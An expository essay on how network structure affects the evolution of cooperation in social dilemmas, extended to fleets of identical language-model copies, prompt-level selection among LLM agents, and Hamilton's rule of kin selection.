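Cooperation can spread on a lattice even without simultaneous updating. Nowak shows a three-by-three block of cooperators spreading through a population of defectors at T = 1.59 when players update one at a time in random order. But random timing makes boundaries ragged, and defectors do better along ragged boundaries than straight ones. Doebeli and Hauert reviewed both sides of this dispute and concluded that clustering reliably helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but the range of payoffs over which they survive depends on the update rule.

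### A game in which a lattice can hurt

Clusters help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but can harm it in the snowdrift game, which looks more favourable to cooperation. In this game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing it costs c and is worth b to each driver. If both shovel, they split the cost. Each driver would rather let the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs to the player on the left are as follows.

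| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Stay in the car** | 2 | 0 |

Here the best choice is always the opposite of the partner's. When cooperators are rare, they earn more than defectors, so even a well-mixed population keeps some of both. With these payoffs, it settles at two thirds cooperators. The average payoff is then 4/3, less than the 1.5 everyone would get if all shovelled.

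Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that placing the snowdrift game on a lattice often reduces cooperation. Hauert's online EvoLudo tutorials explain why by comparing how a broad stripe of cooperators breaks up in the snowdrift game and in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stripe breaks into compact clusters whose members support one another. In the snowdrift game, a player surrounded by cooperators does best by defecting, so defectors spread into the stripe until only thin, branching threads of cooperators remain. If the cost of cooperating is high enough relative to the benefit, cooperators die out on the lattice, even though some would survive in a well-mixed population.

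## Why hubs can help cooperators

Every player on a lattice has the same number of neighbours, while many real networks have hubs. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that hubs greatly help cooperators in simulations. They used scale-free networks, in which most players have few links and a handful have very many. (In the usual version, the number of players with k links falls roughly as 1/k³, so players with 20 links are about an eighth as common as players with 10.)

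### Simulations on scale-free networks

In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) extended the result to a wider range of games. They built networks of 10,000 players, with an average of four links each, using Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert's method. Players join one at a time and tend to link to those who already have many links, so the earliest players become hubs, and most hubs have links to other hubs. Half the players started as cooperators. As in Nowak and May's model, all the players added up their payoffs and then updated together, but each compared itself with only one randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour had earned more, the player copied its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their totals divided by the product of the larger of their numbers of links and the gap between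 the highest and lowest payoffs in a single game.

Santos and colleagues also shuffled the links, keeping each player's number of links the same, to separate the effect of having hubs from the effect of linking them together. Cooperators survived in more prisoner's dilemmas on the shuffled network than on one where most players had similar numbers of links. They did even better on the original network, where the hubs were neighbours and could support one another.

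Cooperators can withstand much more temptation to defect on scale-free networks than on regular ones. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) set R = 1 and S = P = 0, and cooperators dominated their scale-free networks for every temptation T between 1 and 2. Under similar rules on regular networks, cooperators almost disappear once T passes about 1.2.

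### How a hub spreads its strategy

Suppose a hub has eleven neighbours with no other links, and ten of them cooperate. With b = 2 and c = 1, the totals are as follows.

| | Hub | Each cooperating neighbour | Each defecting neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hub cooperates** | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| **Hub defects** | 20 | −1 | 0 |
| **Hub defects and all its neighbours have copied it** | 0 | (none left) | 0 |

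A cooperating hub gains 10 from the cooperators and loses 1 to the defector. It earns more than any of its neighbours, so it never switches. Each generation, the defector compares itself with the hub and has a 7/33 chance (about 21%) of copying it. Once the defector switches, the hub earns 11 and is even harder to displace.

A defecting hub does better at first, but its neighbours soon copy it. Each cooperating neighbour has a 64% chance of switching to defection in the first generation, and once they have all switched, the hub earns nothing from them. If it is also linked to a cooperating hub with ten cooperating neighbours, it earns only 2 from that link, while the other hub earns 9. The defecting hub will then probably copy the cooperating one eventually. In one simulation at T = 1.5, Szolnoki and colleagues saw the last defecting hub switch to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds of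 updating. Its neighbours soon followed, and the share of cooperators rose sharply.

The neighbours copy a hub that has switched to cooperation only if it earns more than they do. This is easy when S = 0, because the hub then loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. At T = 1.5, a defector linked only to the hub earns 1.5, so the hub needs just two cooperating neighbours to earn more, however many defectors surround it. Earning more is much harder in the donation game. If a hub with twelve links switches to cooperation when only one of its neighbours cooperates, it earns 2 − 12 = −10, while each defecting neighbour earns at least 2, so the hub will probably switch back. At least eight of the twelve neighbours would have to cooperate before a defector with no other links would copy the hub.

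This helps to explain why Santos and colleagues found that a low S threatened cooperation more than a high T did. The running example has T = 2 and S = −1, the least favourable value of each that they tested, so their results give little reason to expect hubs to restore cooperation there.

### When extra links are no advantage

A hub's success depends on adding up payoffs across its links. If players compare their average payoff per link instead, the cooperating hub in the example earns 9/11, or about 0.8, while the defector still earns 2. The defector then has no reason to copy the hub, and the hub may copy the defector instead.

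Szolnoki and colleagues gave players a weighted mixture of their total and average payoffs. Cooperation declined steadily as the weight on the total fell. With averages alone, cooperation was about as rare as on regular networks, and cooperators practically died out when T was above 1.2.

Cooperators nevertheless held most of the hubs until the weight on the total was almost zero. Even a small weight matters because hubs can have such large totals. If a hub has 100 links and earns 1 from each, a weight of 1% on its total gives it a score of 1.99, while a player who earns 1 from a single link scores 1. But hubs also changed strategy much more often when the weight was small, so cooperators couldn't hold them long enough to spread.

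Having a link can itself lower a player's payoff. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) subtracted a fixed amount h from each player's payoff for every game, whether they cooperated or defected. This made no difference on a regular network, where everyone lost the same total, but it made a large difference on scale-free networks with an average of eight links per player and the same payoffs (R = 1 and S = P = 0).

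| Fee per game | Effect on a scale-free network |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.24** | Hubs earn most and spread cooperation |
| **0.3** | More cooperation than on a regular network only if T is at most 1.4 |
| **0.6** | More cooperation than on a regular network only if T is at most 1.1 |
| **1** | No advantage over a regular network |
| **2 or more** | Players with few links lose least and rarely change strategy |

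At the highest fees, about half the players were still cooperating after 5,000 generations, whatever the temptation. Masuda attributes this to very slow change and expects cooperation to fall eventually. In the running example, with a fee of h, the cooperating hub's total becomes 9 − 11h and the defecting neighbour's 2 − h, so the hub loses its lead once h reaches 0.7.

The argument that hubs help cooperators assumes that an extra link usually raises a player's total payoff, and that players imitate whoever has the highest total. The second assumption is doubtful for people, because they did not cooperate more when researchers tested them on a network with hubs.

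Within those assumptions, the result is quite robust. Santos and colleagues found much the same pattern in populations of 100 to 100,000 players. Whether players updated together or one at a time also made little difference, although timing matters a good deal on lattices. Other imitation rules gave similar results, provided players never copied a neighbour who earned less and were more likely to copy one who earned much more.

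The final level of cooperation can depend on the starting share of cooperators. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2007), in *Robustness of cooperation in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma on complex networks*, varied this share on networks of 4,000 players. On random networks, where most players had similar numbers of links, cooperators needed a minimum starting share to survive high temptation to defect. On scale-free networks, some cooperation survived from any starting share, as long as the temptation was low enough for both strategies to coexist. But the final level of cooperation depended more on the starting share than it did on random networks.

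### A formula for any fixed network

Simulations cover only the networks tested. Allen, Lippner and colleagues derived an exact condition for selection to favour cooperation on any fixed network, assuming selection is weak (*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, 2016). Their main result uses death-birth updating, where neighbours compete for a vacant place. It also averages each individual's payoffs, so a hub gets no bonus for having many links.

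We can trace each player's strategy back in time to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the neighbour that one copied, and so on. Because payoffs barely affect who copies whom, each step back goes to a random neighbour, and the trail is a random walk. When two players' trails meet, the players inherited their strategy from the same source. The average time two walks take to meet therefore measures how long two players are likely to have different strategies.

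Let tₙ be the average meeting time for two players at opposite ends of an n-step random walk, where the first player is chosen with probability proportional to its number of links. Comparing a cooperator with its competitors then gives the condition.

1. Players who compete for the same place are both neighbours of it, so they are two steps apart.
2. The cooperator always pays c. Its competitor pays only while it also cooperates, so the cooperator's extra cost is proportional to c × t₂.
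3. The cooperator's neighbours are one step away from it, and its competitor's neighbours are three steps away. The cooperator's extra benefit is therefore proportional to b × (t₃ − t₁).
4. If t₃ is greater than t₁, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

Suppose four players are in a line, A–B–C–D. At each step, one of the two walks, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour. If the walks start at A and B, they have a 3/4 chance of meeting on the first move. Otherwise, the walk from B moves to C. The meeting time for A and B is therefore 1 plus a quarter of the meeting time for A and C. Similar equations for the other pairs give these results.

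| Pair | Average meeting time |
|---|---|
| **A and B, or C and D** | 15/7 |
| **B and C** | 23/7 |
| **A and C, or B and D** | 32/7 |
| **A and D** | 39/7 |

A one-step walk is equally likely to use any of the three links, so t₁ is the average of 15/7, 23/7 and 15/7, which is 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start two thirds of the time, where the meeting time is zero. Otherwise it ends two places away, where the meeting time is 32/7, so t₂ is a third of that, or 32/21. The same method gives t₃ = 61/21. The threshold is 32/(61 − 53) = 4, so selection favours cooperation only if the benefit is more than four times the cost. It therefore does not favour cooperation in the running example, where b/c = 2.

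The line is the only one of the six ways to connect four players that can favour cooperation. A ring of four never does, although a long ring can.

### Which networks favour cooperation

Selection can't favour cooperation on a single star under these rules, however large the benefit. When the hub's place is vacant, the outer players compete for it. They all receive the same benefit from the hub, but the cooperators among them lose c, so the defectors always have higher payoffs. When an outer player's place is vacant, only the hub can fill it, so there is no competition.

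Joining two stars changes this. If everyone in one star cooperates and everyone in the other defects, the cooperating hub competes with the defecting star's outer players to replace the defecting hub. The cooperating hub's average payoff is nearly b − c, while the outer players earn nothing. Defectors still have the advantage within each star, but a large enough benefit outweighs it. Allen and colleagues calculated the following thresholds for stars with many outer players.

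| Network | b/c must be above |
|---|---|
| **One star** | No value is enough |
| **Two stars joined at their hubs** | 5/2 |
| **Two stars joined through an outer player of each** | 3 |
| **Four stars with all their hubs linked** | 11/6 |
| **Very many stars with all their hubs linked** | 3/2 |
| **One star with its outer players linked in pairs** | 8 |
| **One star with its outer players linked in a ring** | About 7.7 |

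Selection would therefore favour cooperation in the running example on four joined stars.

Such networks are exceptional. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 players. In 29% of them, no benefit was large enough for selection to favour cooperation. In the rest, the threshold was always above the average number of links per player, and it generally rose with that average. But two networks can have different thresholds even if they have the same number of players with each number of links, so the number of hubs doesn't determine the threshold.

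The most reliable help came from strong ties between pairs. Suppose each player has four neighbours in a large network and interacts with one of them w times as often as with each of the others. The threshold is then (w + 3)²/(w² + 3). It is 4 when all ties are equal and about 1.9 when one is seven times as strong, which is low enough for cooperation to succeed in the running example. As w grows, the threshold approaches 1, and almost any cooperation that produces a net benefit can succeed.

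### Why hubs can also raise the threshold

Under weak selection, hubs generally make cooperation harder. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of network with about four links per player. Cooperation required the highest ratio of benefit to cost on the scale-free network. This is probably because a random player's neighbours tend to be hubs. On many irregular networks, the required ratio is close to the average number of links a neighbour has.

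This doesn't contradict the earlier simulations, which used different rules and measured a different outcome. Santos and colleagues added up each player's payoffs, let them strongly affect imitation, started with half the players cooperating and counted how many cooperators remained. The weak-selection results use average payoffs and concern whether a lone cooperator has more than a 1/N chance of taking over. The strength of selection alone can change the outcome. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) shows a lattice on which one strategy quickly takes over under weak selection, but both persist when selection is ten times stronger.

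Exact formulas also have practical limits. According to their review, a personal laptop doesn't have enough memory to solve the equations for about 1,000 players, although it can simulate 160,000. A lower threshold also doesn't always make one network better for cooperation than another. The threshold is only part of the comparison, according to *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019).

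Researchers have recently found several ways to offset the disadvantage of hubs. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) made each tie's strength inversely proportional to the product of the two players' numbers of links. This weakened the ties between hubs and strengthened those between players with few links. With these weights, networks with hubs could favour cooperation more than regular networks. In the 2006 simulations, by contrast, links between hubs helped cooperation.

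Cooperation can depend on who learns from whom, separately from who plays whom. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) kept the network of games fixed and restricted which partners each player could learn from. The threshold for cooperation fell as the number of partners each player could learn from became more unequal across players. Xiong and colleagues instead let a player's success depend partly on its neighbours' payoffs. A moderate positive weight on those payoffs lowered the threshold. When only one player had such a weight, the effect was roughly proportional to that player's number of links.

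Changing the game can help cooperators even on a star. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) found that mixing the donation game with a second type of game allowed cooperation to evolve there. In *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2024) had each player host a public goods game for itself and its neighbours. On a large star, selection favours cooperation if the pot multiplies contributions by more than 4. But an outer player then faces no dilemma, because it contributes c to its own two-player game and c to the hub's game, and gets back more than 2c from the first alone. Joining the hubs of many stars lowers the threshold to 4/3, where contributing is still a sacrifice.

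*Density amplifiers of cooperation for spatial games* (Svoboda and Chatterjee, 2024) proves that, with added payoffs and strong selection, some networks let a small minority of cooperators take over almost every time. These networks alternate large and small hubs along a line. At T = 2, a large hub has 40 neighbours, each with at most six neighbours of its own. Once a cooperating hub has 12 cooperating neighbours, it earns 12. No neighbour can earn more than that, even by defecting against six cooperators, so the hub is safe and can convert the players around it. In a large enough network, at least one hub will almost certainly reach this point, even if only 5% of players cooperate at the start. On a single star, the outcome depends on whether the hub starts as a cooperator. The proof again sets S = 0, so these hubs lose nothing by cooperating with defectors, whereas in the donation game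 they would.

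## Why structure alone does nothing for copies with one fixed policy

The results on lattices and hubs all come from populations in which players change strategy. Copies that run one fixed policy never do, so these results do not show that network structure would restore cooperation among them.

1. Network reciprocity sustains cooperation by letting better-paid strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour.
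2. A strategy can spread only if the population contains at least two strategies and players have a rule for switching between them.
3. A uniform fleet with frozen weights and fixed instructions has one strategy and no such rule.
4. Network reciprocity therefore can't change how often the fleet cooperates.

The second premise is a version of a general condition for natural selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) takes this condition from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that selection needs variation, heredity and differential propagation (some variants leave more descendants than others). Copies of a model resemble it almost perfectly, so they meet the heredity condition. But a uniform fleet has no variation in policy, and copies that earn more don't leave more descendants.

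The conclusion rules out one mechanism, but a network might still affect the copies' cooperation rate through another, depending on their policy.

### Copies that ignore their neighbours

Suppose every copy cooperates with probability p, whatever it sees. In a fleet of N copies, the expected number of cooperators is Np, so the expected share is p. The calculation doesn't depend on the links between copies, so the result is the same for a ring, a star or any other network. It also holds whether or not the copies' random draws are independent, because expected values add either way.

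With p = 0.7, b = 2 and c = 1, a copy earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 per link on average. A hub with sixteen links therefore earns 11.2 on average, and a copy with one link earns 0.7. Copies with more links earn more, but no copy changes its behaviour as a result.

### Copies that respond in proportion

Language models do, however, react to what others do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. Copies with such a policy can make different moves, and cooperation can spread among them much as it does when players imitate each other.

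In the simplest policy of this kind, a copy cooperates with probability

α + βx,

where x is the share of its neighbours that cooperated in the last round. The number α is how often it cooperates when none of them did, and β is how strongly it responds. Let β be between 0 and 1, and let α + β be at most 1, so that the result is always a probability.

1. A copy's chance of cooperating in the next round is α plus β times the average of its neighbours' chances in this round.
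2. If every copy's chance is α/(1 − β), it stays there, because α + β × α/(1 − β) = α/(1 − β).
3. If some copies are above or below this level, a copy's gap from it in the next round is β times its neighbours' average gap in this round.
4. The largest gap in the network therefore shrinks to at most β times its size each round, and every copy approaches α/(1 − β).

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the long-run average is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. This holds at every node, including hubs, on every network without isolated nodes (a copy with no neighbours has no x to respond to). If all the copies start with the same chance of cooperating, the network doesn't affect the path to this average either. For example, when all of them cooperate in the first round, the expected rate is 60% in the second, 44% in the third and 37.6% in the fourth.

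In a two-player game, x is either 0 or 1, so a model's cooperation rate is α after defection and α + β after cooperation. The table applies the formula to six models from the same study.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | 21% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% | 11% |
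| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1% |

(Llama's β is slightly negative, but the gaps still shrink, so the formula still works.)

The averages depend heavily on how often a model forgives a defection. Gemini 3 Flash returns cooperation more reliably than GPT-4.1, but it almost never forgives, so its average is lower. These figures are rough because the rates come from several games against many opponents, and the formula assumes that a model responds the same way in every round and in proportion to x. Opus copies would also take a long time to settle. If all of them cooperated at first, about 59% would still be cooperating in the tenth round.

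The result seems to hold for some more complicated responses too. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) simulated 10,000 players whose rules were based on how people had played in an earlier experiment. Some players mostly cooperated and some mostly defected. The rest responded to their neighbours and their own last move. If x is the fraction of their neighbours who had cooperated, they cooperated with probability 0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating and 0.15 − 0.1x after defecting. The average level of cooperation was the same on a lattice, on a random network, on a network with hubs and in a well-mixed population. The players had different policies, but none copied a player who scored higher, so variation alone wasn't enough for network reciprocity.

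Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggested that networks may make no difference under any rule that ignores neighbours' payoffs. They cited *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), which covers players who choose whatever would have been best against their neighbours' last moves. In a prisoner's dilemma, such players defect at every node, whatever the network. But Roca and colleagues found that lattices did change the outcome in coordination games, which suggests that the claim has exceptions.

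### Policies that make the network matter

One exception is a policy that responds to the number of cooperating neighbours instead of their share. Suppose a copy cooperates with probability 0.2, plus 0.1 for each neighbour that cooperated in the last round. If every copy has four neighbours, this is the same as the policy with α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, and the average is again 1/3. On a ring, where every copy has two neighbours, the average is 1/4. On a lattice with eight neighbours, a copy whose neighbours all cooperated is certain to cooperate, so if the whole fleet ever cooperates in the same round, it will cooperate in every later round.

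Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, used responses measured in experiments to calculate how often people would cooperate on different networks. If people respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate, the average cooperation rate is about 35% on any network. If they respond to the number of neighbours who cooperate, the average rises by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra neighbour. The experiments fit either assumption.

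Another exception is a threshold policy, which cooperates only if enough others just did. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for group games and turn them into code. For a four-player public goods game, the models were told to put the group first. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies were on average closest to the rule of cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated. Those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to the rule of cooperating if at least one had.

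Simplified versions of these two rules give very different results on small networks. In the table, a copy cooperates with probability 0.9 if its rule's condition is met and 0.1 if it isn't. The last row shows a proportional policy with the same extremes.

| Policy | Two copies | Ring of four | Star of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9 if all neighbours cooperated, otherwise 0.1** | 50% | 14% | 26% |
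| **0.9 if any neighbour cooperated, otherwise 0.1** | 50% | 86% | 74% |
| **0.1 + 0.8x** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the ring, copies on opposite sides have the same two neighbours, which are also opposite each other. Two opposite copies both cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if both neighbours cooperated in the last round, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 otherwise. If u is the long-run probability that two opposite copies both cooperate, then u = 0.81u + 0.01(1 − u), which gives u = 0.05. Under the first policy, each copy then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. In the star, all four outer copies rarely cooperate at once, so the hub mostly defects, and the outer copies then mostly defect too.

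Structure can therefore change how often a uniform fleet cooperates, but the same network can raise cooperation under one policy and lower it under another. These figures would be the same for any payoffs b and c, so the effect is not network reciprocity, and the theory of lattices and hubs cannot be used to choose a network.

A fixed policy can also include a rule for imitation. If every copy did whatever its highest-scoring neighbour did in the last round, the copies would behave exactly like Nowak and May's players, except that they would copy moves instead of strategies. Clusters of cooperators could then grow even though the weights never changed. But language models don't seem to imitate this way by default. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) studied networked agents that repeatedly guessed positions and could see each other's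 guesses. Language models copied their neighbours more often than any other type of agent in the study, but their copying had the weakest association with payoff.

A prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests something similar. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, the prompts showed each agent its neighbours' moves and payoffs, so copies of Llama 4 could have imitated the successful ones. The copies also often didn't respond in proportion to their neighbours' cooperation, which was another way the network could have affected the outcome. Even so, they cooperated at similar rates on both networks, 29% of the time on the lattice and 31% on the network with hubs.

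### Where selection can enter

Selection becomes possible once something in the fleet can vary and successful versions can spread. It need not be the weights.

| What varies | How a successful version spreads | What a network could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the moves** | It doesn't | Affect cooperation through the way the policy responds to neighbours |
| **Prompts** | Agents or their operators copy prompts that did well | Let cooperative prompts cluster, if copying follows the links |
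| **Users' choice of model or instructions** | Users switch to what worked for others | Let cooperative choices cluster, if users copy those their agents deal with |
| **Weights** | The developer trains and releases a new version | Very little, if the new version replaces the old one everywhere |

A new version of a model, with different weights, can cooperate far more or far less than the one before it. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality*, cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Models with similar averages can also cooperate for different lengths of time. In the last of ten rounds, when no one could punish a defection any more, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, while Gemini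 3 Pro, which had cooperated 86.9% of the time at the start, never did.

Reinforcement learning selects among attempts during training, but the developer then gives the resulting weights to every copy. Even if the training data came from copies on a lattice, all their experience would go into one update, so a cluster of cooperators could never grow by replacing the defectors next to it. That could happen if firms trained their own versions of a model and copied each other's methods.

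Pilgrim and colleagues showed that selection can act on the prompts of copies whose weights are frozen. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, and only their system prompts differed. The researchers replaced agents that ran out of money with new ones, whose prompts were rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When each token of output cost money instead, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because shorter answers left less room to work through the problem. The agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory, so they couldn't have adapted deliberately.

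The researchers also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although the rise was not statistically significant. Rewriting may therefore change prompts in a particular direction even without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes lacked such a control. In that experiment, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o.

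Neither experiment tested a network, but *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) did. Fifty agents running GPT-4o played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks, and their prompts replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on all the networks, but its stability depended heavily on their structure. These results fit the argument above because the agents had the same weights but different prompts, so the network could affect which prompts spread.

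People who use AI agents may copy whatever instructions seem to work for others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, simulated this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). Each population had twelve players, all using the same model but with different attitudes. Everyone played everyone else for 1,000 rounds. The simulation then picked a player, with probability proportional to its payoff, and replaced a random player with a copy of it. This continued until only one attitude was left.

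Aggressive strategies took over in 14% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and 4% with Claude when the starting mix was even, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The length of the game helps explain this. Most of the cooperative strategies repaid cooperation and punished defection, so they earned about 3 points per round with each other, while ChatGPT's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 with each other and 2.09 against cooperative ones. But when eight of the twelve players started as aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 66% of the ChatGPT runs, almost exactly their starting share.

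Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the simulation with four newer models and three styles of prompt. When the population started evenly split, aggression won 2% to 27% of the time. When it started with an aggressive majority and each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time. Repetition therefore gives cooperative instructions an advantage, but errors can remove it, even with the same models and selection method.

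Larger groups make cooperation harder. In a 2026 study, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be selfish or collective. Users tended to copy others who earned more.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
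| **Preventing a shared disaster** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a shared resource** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

(Welfare is the players' total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total to the highest.)

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to chance. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective users, who then earn enough for others to copy them, so chance can produce assortment without a network. Group size also changes the incentive in the public goods game, where a player gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference comes from selection.

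**Users' choice of model.** In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their savings with a known probability. A fair share is 20 units per player over the whole game. When the risk of loss is 10%, players expect 36 units each if they all keep everything, and keep 20 if they all contribute a fair share. When the risk is 90%, they expect 4 each if they all keep everything. Above 50%, a player does best by contributing a fair share if the others do too, so the game isn't always a prisoner's dilemma.

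Six copies of the same model mostly played as if they had a fixed rule. Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only cost them money, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped giving at zero risk but still gave a fair share when the risk was 10%.

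The models did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues paired each one with five scripted players who always gave the same amount. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what it gave, while the risk explained at most 5%. A group of identical copies would not have revealed this, because copies that all give a fair share never meet partners who give more or less.

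Mixed groups could do worse than we would expect from either the cooperative model's results or a random choice of models. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced a Gemini copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round, even when the pool was just short of the target.

The researchers then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would prevail if users copied those who earned more. In a population of six, all playing in one group, imitation favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, the groups reached their target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini prevailed at 50% and 90% risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini happened at a population of only seven or eight, but not when payoffs only weakly influenced imitation.

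Within a group, the member who gives the least always ends up with the most, even if the whole group does badly as a result. Users who compare themselves only with their own group will therefore copy the free-rider. In a larger population, users can also see that groups made up entirely of Gemini do well.

In all these simulations, any user can copy any other. Real users may mostly copy the people or firms that their agents deal with, and neighbours on such a network would come to use similar agents. But if a firm looks only at its direct partners, the partner that exploits it will look the most successful. A network of users is more likely to support cooperation if users can also see how agents do in other groups.

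## How copies differ from genetic relatives

Genetic relatives often cooperate because selection favoured genes for helping kin. A worker bee will die defending its colony, and nearly all the cells in an animal's body work for offspring that other cells will produce. Copies of a model are more alike than siblings, since they share all their weights rather than half their genes, but they have no such history of selection, so their similarity need not lead them to cooperate.

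### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread. Suppose an animal gives up c offspring so that a relative can have b more. The relative may carry the same gene, so the gene can gain more through the relative than it loses through the helper. It spreads when

rb > c,

where r is the relatedness of the two animals. Without inbreeding, r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. With b = 2 and c = 1, a gene for helping full siblings just breaks even. Hamilton's own example from 1971 was a prisoner's dilemma between siblings in which every payoff was 2 higher than in the running example, and he too found that the incentive to defect was exactly zero.

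It is tempting to read r as the share of genes that two individuals have in common. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected to Hamilton's theory on this basis. All members of a species share more than 99% of their genes, he argued, so selection ought to favour altruism towards everyone. But r measures how much more alike two individuals are than two random members of the population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

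r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄),

where Q is the probability that the two carry the same version of a gene and Q̄ is the probability for a random pair. Suppose 10% of a population carries a gene for helping, and each individual gets its version from one parent at random. Two strangers have the same version 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). Two siblings have the same version 91% of the time, because half the time they got it from the same parent and otherwise they are like strangers. Their relatedness is therefore 0.09/0.18 = 1/2.

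Biologists also define r as a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that best predicts a partner's genes from one's own. In the same example, a carrier's sibling has a 55% chance of carrying the gene and a non-carrier's sibling has a 5% chance, so the slope is again 1/2. The slope is a covariance divided by a variance, like the ratio that determines what a copy can learn from its own choice. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* points out that r in this sense includes similarity that doesn't come from family ties. For example, a "greenbeard" gene makes its carriers recognisable and causes them to help one another.

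In a uniform fleet, all copies are the same, so Q and Q̄ are both 1 and the formula for relatedness gives 0/0, which is undefined. Relatedness can be defined in a mixed market. If half the agents run one model, half run another, and each agent meets only agents running the same model, then r is 1. But Hamilton's rule would predict which model spreads only if the agents' payoffs determined how many copies of each model there were.

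A positive r also needs an explanation. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares the most general version of Hamilton's rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes, which is true but doesn't explain why anyone won. To explain why animals cooperate, biologists have to find out what makes partners alike, such as an ability to recognise kin or a habit of settling close to home. Hamilton originally assumed that costs and benefits add up, as they do in the donation game. The general version drops this assumption, but Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, found that its cost term can differ from the cost an experiment would measure.

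### Meeting one's own type

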